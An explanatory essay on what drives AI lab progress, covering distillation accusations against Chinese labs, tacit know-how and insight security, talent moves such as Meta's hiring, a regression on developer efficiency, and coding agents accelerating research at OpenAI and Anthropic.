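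Microsoft's training "without distillation from third-party models" still used synthetic data. Microsoft trained three specialist models, for science and maths, agentic coding, and helpfulness and safety, then fine-tuned a single model on their outputs. It also used language models to filter the training text, extract problems from textbooks, grade answers and generate 130,000 tool-use tasks. It used a third-party model, a small open-weight Qwen, to find near-duplicate documents. Microsoft collected web pages until September 2025, when reasoning models' output was widespread online, so its filters probably missed some.

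Microsoft used money and compute in place of a teacher model. It pretrained its model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and it also licensed data and paid contractors to rate answers. It turned millions of documents into over 5 million science and maths problems, and built more than 265,000 verified software tasks from public code. The project shows that a rich company can do without a teacher's reasoning, but it doesn't show that a small lab could.

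The three Chinese models below offer a rough comparison, because Anthropic has accused all their developers of distilling Claude. Each developer reported its own model's scores.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5.1 (Zhipu AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 94.5% | 96.4% | Not reported | 95.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 84.2% | 90.5% | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 52.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 58.4% |
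| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.0% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 69.0% |

Microsoft's model is almost level in maths, a few points behind on science and software tasks, and more than 20 points behind on command-line tasks. We would expect this pattern if Claude's outputs had helped the Chinese labs mainly with agentic work, which is what Anthropic says Moonshot and Zhipu collected them for. But it could also be because Microsoft hadn't trained its model specifically on command-line tasks, and because this was its first reasoning model, while the Chinese labs had built several.

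### The dispute over Chinese progress

The strongest claim about industrial-scale distillation is that it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Washington believes this, according to a US official who took part in or knew of talks with Chinese regulators in July 2026 and who spoke to Reuters (in an article carried by AsiaOne). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In February, Anthropic made a slightly weaker claim than Washington's, writing that the Chinese labs' advances depend in significant part on capabilities taken from American models.

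Lambert accepts that Anthropic has reason to be concerned, but doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. He agrees that it can bring large gains where a lab has no training pipeline, and that Claude was an unusually good teacher model for agentic work at the time. In his later article he argues that distillation is becoming less important. Supervised fine-tuning used to provide most of the improvement over a base model, but labs now get much more of it from reinforcement learning. He adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 probably came out too early to have benefited from Claude Fable 5.

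Some critics of the American claims go further and argue that Chinese labs would barely slow down if they lost access. They say a lack of initial worked solutions rarely holds reinforcement learning back. In their view, the harder problems are building varied tasks, designing checks that a model can't cheat, and keeping training stable. A lab has to solve these itself. They add that Chinese labs could pay experts in China for worked solutions, and that the labs use Claude only because it is cheaper and faster.

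R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 are evidence for the critics' view on reasoning in maths and science, because both models became strong without examples from a better one. DeepSeek, which developed R1-Zero, is also one of the accused labs. The two models are weaker evidence about agentic coding, the focus of much of the collection that Anthropic describes. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software tasks for R1, partly because checking each attempt took so long, and it reported no great improvement over V3 on those tasks.

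Chinese labs kept evading Anthropic's bans, which suggests that they thought Claude's outputs were worth the trouble. This counts somewhat against the critics, but labs might do the same whether they depend on distillation or just save money by it. If a closed model's answers cost a hundredth as much as an expert's, a lab would try hard to get them even if it could afford the expert.

Washington's claim also doesn't explain why the gap has remained fairly steady for much of the time. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to compute, because the gap in computing power between American and Chinese labs hasn't changed much either. Distillation could still be helping the Chinese labs keep pace, but its contribution is hard to separate from that of compute, published methods and the labs' own research. To test it directly, a lab would have to train the same large model twice, once with a closed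 model's outputs and once without, and nobody has published such an experiment.

Both sides have reasons to see the evidence their way. American officials and Anthropic want to justify chip controls, while Lambert builds open models with synthetic data and would be worse off if distillation became harder. He and Anthropic still agree that copying a capability can be much quicker than developing it. They disagree mostly about how many capabilities this applies to and how much work remains after the copying.

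Lambert gives CritPt, a physics test on which American labs are far ahead, as an example of where distillation still helps. A lab that is behind could collect similar problems and use a frontier model's solutions for a first round of fine-tuning. It would then have to generate and filter more data with its own model and do extensive reinforcement learning. Without the frontier model, it would have to hire physicists or wait until its own model could solve enough problems to learn from. Losing access would therefore hurt most in subjects where its own model still fails almost every time.

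## What employees know that is not written down

A lab that can't copy a stronger model's answers has to solve problems itself, so its progress depends on what its staff know. Some of that knowledge is tacit, learned by doing. The classic study of how such knowledge spreads is about physicists trying to build a laser.

### Learning to build a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days. Physicists soon published a good deal about it. The sociologist Harry Collins traced how the design reached seven British laboratories, and reports in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried.

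The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked at one. Often the first attempt after a visit failed too, and the physicists had to call again or go back.

Some builders held details back on purpose. They told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they hadn't thought to ask about. In other cases the builders didn't know which details mattered. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire between a heavy capacitor and the laser's upper electrode had to be short, because a long wire slows down changes in the current. People who had seen a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, but those working from a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench and used a longer wire, and their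 lasers didn't work.

Builders could also pass on false beliefs. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British team found it impossible to make. Another team filed its electrodes roughly into shape by hand, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the lack of cooperation had wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

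He left open the possibility that a team could succeed without such contact. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so skilled teams could work out a lot for themselves. AI researchers have a further advantage because they can copy code exactly and run many experiments quickly, which is how the *DAPO* team made up for the gaps in DeepSeek's report.

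One British laboratory failed to build a TEA laser and bought one instead. Three of the seven laboratories mainly wanted the beam for other experiments, so a bought laser would have suited them. People who download a model's weights similarly get something that works but learn little about how to make it, although a laser's owner can at least learn something about its construction by measuring the wires.

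### What experienced staff know

Staff at an AI lab remember the failed experiments that papers tend to leave out. Published cost figures can leave them out too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, notes that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model excluded earlier research and trial experiments. It cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, though that hardware also served other purposes.

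A recruit who remembers which experiments failed at one lab could save another lab from repeating them. In an invented example, a lab tests 40 changes to its training method. A small test costs 1% as much as a final training run, and a larger one costs 5%. Eight changes pass the small test, and two of those also pass the larger one, so the lab has spent 80% of the cost of a final run to find two improvements. A rival that reads about them can repeat both tests on both changes for 12%. But if the rival looks for further improvements, it will probably think of many of the changes the first lab rejected. Repeating half of the tests on rejected changes would cost another 34%, which the recruit could have saved. The recruit could also mislead the rival, because a change that failed in one lab's setup may work in another's.

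Staff also know which mixture of training data worked. A developer has to choose how much web text, code, mathematics and other material to use, and in what order. Even six kinds of text, with shares set in steps of ten percentage points, allow 3,003 mixtures. The final mixture is a short list of numbers, which a lab can keep secret but an employee could easily write down. The employee would find it harder to explain how to tell from a model's weaknesses which number to change.

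Debugging a large training run takes judgement. Partway through, the model's errors may suddenly jump. The engineers can wait for the model to recover, go back to a saved version, skip some of the data or take smaller training steps. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a wasted day on 10,000 chips costs $480,000. An engineer who has seen the same pattern before may recognise the cause within minutes. A newcomer with a written list of remedies would still have to recognise which problem they were looking at.

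Researchers also learn to judge which results from small-scale experiments will hold up in a large model. Fitted curves, such as Moonshot's, help with this, but researchers still have to decide which curves to trust and which changes are worth an expensive test.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Some valuable knowledge is secret but not tacit, so a researcher could explain the main idea in a short conversation. Buck Shlegeris gives two examples in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws imply that, for a given amount of compute, developers should train smaller models on more text than they had been using. OpenAI also kept its work on reasoning models private for about ten months before it released o1.

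Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for both kinds of knowledge. Some insights fit in a few sentences, while others consist of tens of thousands of lines of code. The researchers see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism in the transformer, for example, is simple enough to give away in a casual conversation.

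The table compares what each kind of knowledge requires of a rival.

| Knowledge | Could someone write it down? | Do published weights reveal it? | How a rival can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple idea, such as using a smaller model and more text | Yes, in a sentence | Sometimes in part | Conversation, publication or its own tests |
| The data mixture | Yes, in a short table | Hardly at all | Hiring or many small tests |
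| Failed experiments | Mostly, but few labs publish them | No | Hiring or repeating the failures |
| Judgement about large runs | Only in part | No | Working with experienced people, or practice |

Weights do reveal some insights, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. In the first row, the weights would show the model's size but not how much text it was trained on.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

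RAND had already studied how labs could protect their weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same approach to insights. They consulted 20 specialists in AI research and security through a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews, then listed 44 ways someone could obtain a lab's insights without permission. Most of these also apply to weights, but six are new, mainly because people can communicate an insight by talking about it or showing it on a screen.

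The specialists rated how feasible each route would be for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a leading state with $1 billion. They rated leaks through people highly feasible for all five. Employees can accidentally reveal something in conversation or in a conference talk, and former employees take what they know with them. Several of these routes rely on carelessness inside the lab, so the person who benefits needs little skill.

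A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are also in laptops, documents, messages and people's heads, because researchers need them to do their work. A thief can run stolen weights immediately, while someone who obtains an insight needs compute, data and engineers to use it. But the same insight can be used in many successive models, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model.

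One recommendation is to divide knowledge so that few employees know everything. At the highest level of protection, nobody could work on more than one of the most sensitive projects, work remotely or travel freely, and some staff might live on site. The specialists agreed that dividing knowledge was essential but disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worthwhile. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so a lab that kept its projects strictly apart would slow its research.

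The ratings reflect how easily the specialists thought insights could leak, not how many have leaked or how much rivals have gained. They show that restricting the release of weights would leave many other routes open, and a lab could still lose its best ideas through its own staff.

### How far ahead insiders can see

Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to quantify what insiders know. He compares having a job at a frontier lab with having a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know a certain number of months from now, including rumours. He guesses that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. The AI company staff he has asked tend to give similar answers, though he hasn't done a proper survey.

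He is asking about information that would help him make AI go well, rather than help a rival build a stronger model. He thinks the most useful inside information is how companies train their models to behave safely and how they respond to problems, followed by advance knowledge of what new models can do. He ranks new algorithms and architectures last, partly because he thinks they rarely matter for safety.

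The estimate still has some bearing on capabilities research, because Shlegeris also argues that the labs have little "secret sauce". He points out that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. If the closed labs had many powerful secrets, we would expect a larger gap. He concedes that this comparison makes the open-weight developers' methods look better than they are, since many of these developers probably trained on stronger models' outputs.

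But the figure of 2.5 months doesn't measure how long a rival would take to catch up without inside help. Shlegeris hears industry gossip and talks to lab employees all the time, so he would gain less from a job at a lab than a researcher with no such contacts. The crystal ball also shows only what he will eventually hear, which may never include failed experiments or data mixtures. And knowing what a lab did wouldn't give him the skill to do it.

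He expects the gap to shrink as long as competition pushes companies to release their models quickly. It could grow again if one lab pulled far ahead, for example because its own AI was speeding up its research. That lab could hold back its models without falling behind, and two months of inside information would cover much more progress than it does today.

### Meta's new team

If staff carry important knowledge with them, a lab that hires enough of a rival's researchers should improve. Meta tried this on an unusual scale after its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer (Fortune, 2026). By July it had hired seven researchers from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic (Jackson, 2025, *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*). Shengjia Zhao, who helped create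 ChatGPT at OpenAI, became the new group's chief scientist (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

Nine months later the group released its first model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the team had rebuilt its pretraining methods. From tests on small models, the team estimated that the new methods reach the same capability as Llama 4 Maverick's with less than a tenth of the compute.

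This comparison is more informative than a benchmark score because it measures what each method achieves with a given amount of compute, so a bigger final training run can't explain the difference. Progress across the field explains some of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of ordinary progress would have made training 2.8 times as efficient, which leaves a further gain of at least 3.5 times. Llama 4 was also a weak starting point, so part of the remaining gain may have come from adopting methods that rivals already used, and people hired from those rivals could have helped with this.

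But Meta changed much more than its staff. Mark Zuckerberg pledged hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres within days of announcing the new division, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025). More compute lets a team run more experiments, which can improve its methods as well as its final models. Meta also improved its data by working with over 1,000 physicians on health training data, and a separate unit was building what an internal memo called a "data engine", according to Fortune.

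Meta's new team may have relied on open weights. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg's sources said the team was using Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to train the model, then known as Avocado. The sources didn't explain how. If the team wanted another model's outputs as training data, open models would have let it avoid the terms that closed developers impose. This is some evidence that open weights can help even a very rich company, though Meta could presumably have spent more on compute and people instead.

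In October 2026 Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Wang called them competitive with the best in the world. Meta's own benchmarks supported him, but Fried (2026) noted in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that nobody had yet tested the models independently. They are even weaker evidence about know-how than Muse Spark, because Meta trained them at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the new models' strength on unfamiliar tasks to larger base models.

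Meta's recovery is consistent with a large benefit from hiring, but we can't tell from it how large the benefit was. To estimate that, we would need to see a similar company make the same investments in compute and data without recruiting its rivals' staff.

### New labs and trade secrets

Anthropic is probably the best example of know-how moving between companies. Former OpenAI employees, including several who had worked on GPT-3, founded it in 2021 and released their first Claude model to the public in 2023. The founders had to train their own models, but unlike most people outside OpenAI, they already knew how to do it at GPT-3's scale. They also raised a great deal of money for compute, and their experience would have been of little use without it.

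Two later companies also had unusually experienced founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Both companies have had trouble keeping people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta and that Lilian Weng, who was reportedly returning to OpenAI, became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left too, some for OpenAI.

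Researchers told Axios that access to compute mattered to them when choosing an employer. That makes sense if their knowledge is most valuable at a company with enough compute to use it. Researchers also change labs so often that it is hard for any lab to keep a simple idea to itself for long. Tacit knowledge probably moves less easily, because some of it is spread across a team. An engineer who leaves may know how to rescue a failing training run but depend on colleagues who built the monitoring tools and prepared the data.

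Court cases, even successful ones, reveal little about tacit knowledge, because a company can sue over a file or a specific secret but not over a former employee's general skill. California, where many AI companies are based, also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so the most common way for know-how to spread is legal and leaves few records. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. The allegation is unproven, and the Axios account doesn't link it to methods for training models.

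Open weights may matter more for how people gain this experience. A student who can download a capable base model can practise fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, see training runs fail, and take those skills to a company. If new open models stopped appearing, students would have to practise on older ones, but they would still learn a lot because training those models also involves instability and badly designed rewards. Open weights give students little practice in large-scale pretraining, which usually requires a job at a company with enough compute.

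### MIT's search for "secret sauce"

Another way to look for know-how is to ask whether some developers get better results from the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and adjusted the scores so that guessing would earn zero. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. They then fitted this equation:

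ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score and c is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which lets scores rise steeply in the middle of the scale and flatten out near 100%. δ is the progress shared by all developers in a given period, ν is the developer's advantage, and ε is the remainder for the individual model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

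A developer's advantage can also be expressed as how many times as much compute a small developer would need to get the same score. This factor is 10 to the power of ν/β. Microsoft's ν is 1.407, so a small developer would need about 60 times as much compute to match it. The table gives the factor for all ten major developers.

| Developer | Estimated advantage (ν) | Compute efficiency compared with small developers |
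|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61 times |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60 times |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 23 times |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 times |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 times |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7 times |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 times |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5 times |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 times |

These estimates are not a reliable ranking of skill. DeepSeek comes last, although other labs have adopted several of its methods. The estimates for the leading closed labs are also extremely uncertain. OpenAI's standard error implies that its efficiency could be anywhere from about a fifth of small developers' to more than 500 times theirs. The team had to rely on a website's estimates of the size and training data of many large closed models. In a separate regression on the 61 larger models from major developers, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic rank highest.

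The developer's advantage also covers much more than tacit knowledge. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and good engineering among its possible sources, but they don't say which explains Microsoft's result. A plausible explanation is Microsoft's small Phi models, which it trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT models. The regression counts the compute used to train a Phi model but not the compute used to train its teacher. If this explanation is right, much of Microsoft's apparent advantage came from access to a closed model.

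Nvidia's result has a similar problem. Its Minitron 4B was the smallest model from a major developer to reach a score of 15%. The study puts its training compute at 10^21.4 calculations, enough to train a model with 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia had made Minitron by cutting down one of its larger models and training the result to imitate the original, and the figure evidently leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

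Models from the same developer also vary widely in how efficiently they use compute. After adjusting for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a set of hard maths problems the difference was 186 times, which suggests that some developers had deliberately trained particular models for maths. So either a company's know-how doesn't produce equally efficient models every time, or a single test can't measure that know-how reliably.

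At the frontier, compute seems to matter much more than any of this. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. They compared the top model in the first period of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The adjusted score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and training compute grew about 5,000-fold.

| Source of the change | Contribution to log-odds |
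|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Differences specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

More compute alone would account for the whole improvement. Compute remained the largest factor when the team left out the closed models whose size it had taken from the website. But the 5,000-fold increase probably overstates how fast the frontier grew, because OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, four months before Llama 2 came out.

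The equation also counts gains that depend on know-how as gains from compute. A lab can't use thousands of times as much compute just by buying more chips. Its engineers have to keep the chips working together, keep training stable, and choose a design that still works at that size. When they succeed, the regression counts the higher score as an effect of compute. Failed attempts may be missing from the data because the lab may never release those models.

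A comparison across two years also differs from a comparison of rivals at one time. Two leading labs may have similar amounts of compute, so even a twofold difference in efficiency could decide which has the better model. The study is more discouraging for a follower lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute. It would need to be ten times as efficient as the leaders to match them, and they can also hire people to improve their own efficiency.

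Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they couldn't measure the compute those models use while answering. When they added the ten excluded models, including o1, compute explained somewhat less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. Their data ends in March 2025, so it misses most of the period in which labs have relied on reinforcement learning for gains.

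## Using closed models to carry out the research

Labs now give their models some of the work their researchers used to do. A coding agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read files, write and run code, look at the results and try again. A researcher might ask one to program a new training method, test it on a small model and monitor a longer run overnight. Better models can finish longer tasks without help, so access to the best model speeds up research even for a lab that never trains on the model's answers.

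OpenAI has published two detailed accounts of this work, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Until June, they had done less work than the people. The agents wrote code, monitored training runs and answered technical questions. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

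### Models a lab keeps and models it sells

A frontier lab's staff can use a new model before anyone else. Outsiders have to wait until the lab sells access, and they may never get some models. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that labs can use a new model for their own research in the meantime and spend heavily on running it.

The spending matters even after the model goes on sale. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, up from just over $600 in mid-August, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar rate of growth, though part of it may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

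If an outside lab bought that much AI for 100 researchers, it would pay $240,000 a day, or $60 million over 250 working days. That is more than two fifths of what MiniMax spent on all its research compute in a year. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its researchers can use agents for work that a customer would find too expensive. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex, while use elsewhere is lower and more uneven.

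### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person, and then how often agents complete such tasks without human help.

| Estimated time for a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

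OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate in the course of their work, so the tasks aren't a representative sample of AI research. OpenAI warns that the researchers may also have changed what they delegated between March and October. Suppose an agent always completes 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If researchers raised the routine share of their requests from 26% to 72%, the success rate would double from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agent. The table could also understate the agents' improvement, because people tend to delegate harder tasks as they come to trust a tool.

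The grading is also limited, because for the September report OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention, so an agent that can't finish alone may still save a researcher most of a day.

### From finished tasks to faster progress

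Completing more tasks speeds up a research project only as far as the remaining work allows. Let p be the share of the project's time that agents can take over, and s how many times faster they do that part. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents take over 60% of the work and do it four times as fast, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if they did their part instantly, it would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the remaining 40% would still take people as long as before. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck.

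Compute is another limit. An agent can write the code for 20 experiments in an afternoon, but the lab still needs chips to run them. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot in that time, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. That implies a team would need roughly 43% more compute, or 67% more people, to make up for losing its agents. The question was hypothetical, the researchers had built their working day around agents, and their answers don't show what they would give up to avoid a slightly worse agent. Still, the answers suggest that agents are worth a great deal to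 a lab, though much less than the tenfold compute advantage that the leaders have over some follower labs.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a lab's models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

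The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding 19 months (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

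In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these two figures to estimate that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. One way to get 1.7 is to raise the total speed-up to the power of 0.8, which treats AI and everything else as factors that multiply together. The table applies the same formula to METR's other results.

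| METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | Total speed-up | Part due to AI, if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from alternative analyses | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Result when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Main conclusion | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| Highest result from alternative analyses | 2.9 times | 2.3 times |

The estimate therefore depends on METR's choice of analysis and on a guess about AI's share, which METR calls substantially uncertain. METR offers two explanations for the lower result with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

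If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, it must have raised researchers' productivity by more than that. Suppose labour and compute contribute equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. With compute unchanged, staff would have to do 2.9 times as much work to make progress 1.7 times as fast. Forecasters therefore distinguish a speed-up in progress from "coding uplift", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

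The result surprised the forecasters, because in August even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. The authors now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI doubling the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

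Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. He compares the length of task that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with the length predicted from test scores. For September, the prediction was 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI. He argues that test designers prefer tasks with clear answers, while real research is messier. METR's finding about Anthropic concerns how fast models improve on well-defined tasks, so Naam's argument doesn't contradict it. But his argument makes it risky to assume that twice the progress on an index means twice the progress in everything a lab wants its models to do.

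METR also compared Anthropic with its own past. For a follower lab, the more important comparison is with a rival that uses a slightly weaker agent. The advantage over that rival must be smaller than the advantage of using AI over not using it.

### Fourteen days without the newest model

Anthropic is now testing a rule that deliberately creates this situation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes measures including a legal speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. Under the trial rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Staff can still use older models for that research during the wait, and the rule doesn't stop them from using the new one for safety research.

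Judging by a simple calculation, the wait slows Anthropic's research only slightly. Suppose AI currently makes progress 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model would raise this to 1.7. In fourteen days with the old model, Anthropic would then lose 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 days of progress at the pace without AI. If the staff had to stop using AI altogether, they would lose 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 days. The wait would matter much only if the new model were a much bigger improvement than this.

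Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer wholly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters story that Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* summarises.

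The rule makes sense only if Anthropic thinks its newest model speeds up capabilities research, since otherwise the delay wouldn't slow that research. But Anthropic chose a delay it could easily tolerate, so the length of the delay is weak evidence of how large the speedup is.

Losing access to one model can also have less effect than expected because labs find other uses for their resources. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. The computing assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, so OpenAI's total computing for reinforcement learning barely changed. The researchers presumably considered some of the replacement work less valuable.

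### Replacing a closed agent with an open one

Researchers who used only open-weight agents would always be working with older technology. Open models lag by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, almost nine times as long as Anthropic's wait.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of what a team would lose by switching to an agent four months behind. If OpenAI's agents improved steadily from March to October, they completed about 33% of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in June, compared with 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate was about 22% in June, compared with 35% in October. On these assumptions, the team would lose more than a quarter of the unaided successes on the shorter tasks and more than a third on the longer ones. The real loss could be larger, because OpenAI's staff may use models that are ahead of anything on sale, and because a lag on a general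 index may not match the lag on research work.

The weaker model falls further behind on longer tasks because errors accumulate. Suppose one agent gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and neither can repair a mistake. The first will complete a ten-step task 90% of the time and the second 82%. On a 50-step task, their success rates fall to 61% and 36%. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, but a weaker agent probably catches fewer.

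Open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 nevertheless do well on standard tests of software work, completing more than half of the tasks according to their developers. Naam's comparison is a reason not to expect the same success on a lab's real projects, though it applies to closed models too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A fair test would give an open and a closed agent the same research tasks, tools and budget.

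A cheaper agent can make more attempts on the same budget. An agent that succeeds 33% of the time would succeed at least once in two independent attempts 55% of the time, which is better than a single attempt by an agent that succeeds 46% of the time. In practice, an agent often fails twice for the same reason, and the researcher needs a quick way to recognise the successful attempt. Repeated attempts could work for speeding up code, where a program can check the result and time it, but they wouldn't work for watching a training run, where an agent has to notice the problem when it happens. A lab can also fine-tune an open-weight agent on its own private code and run it without sending that code to a competitor.

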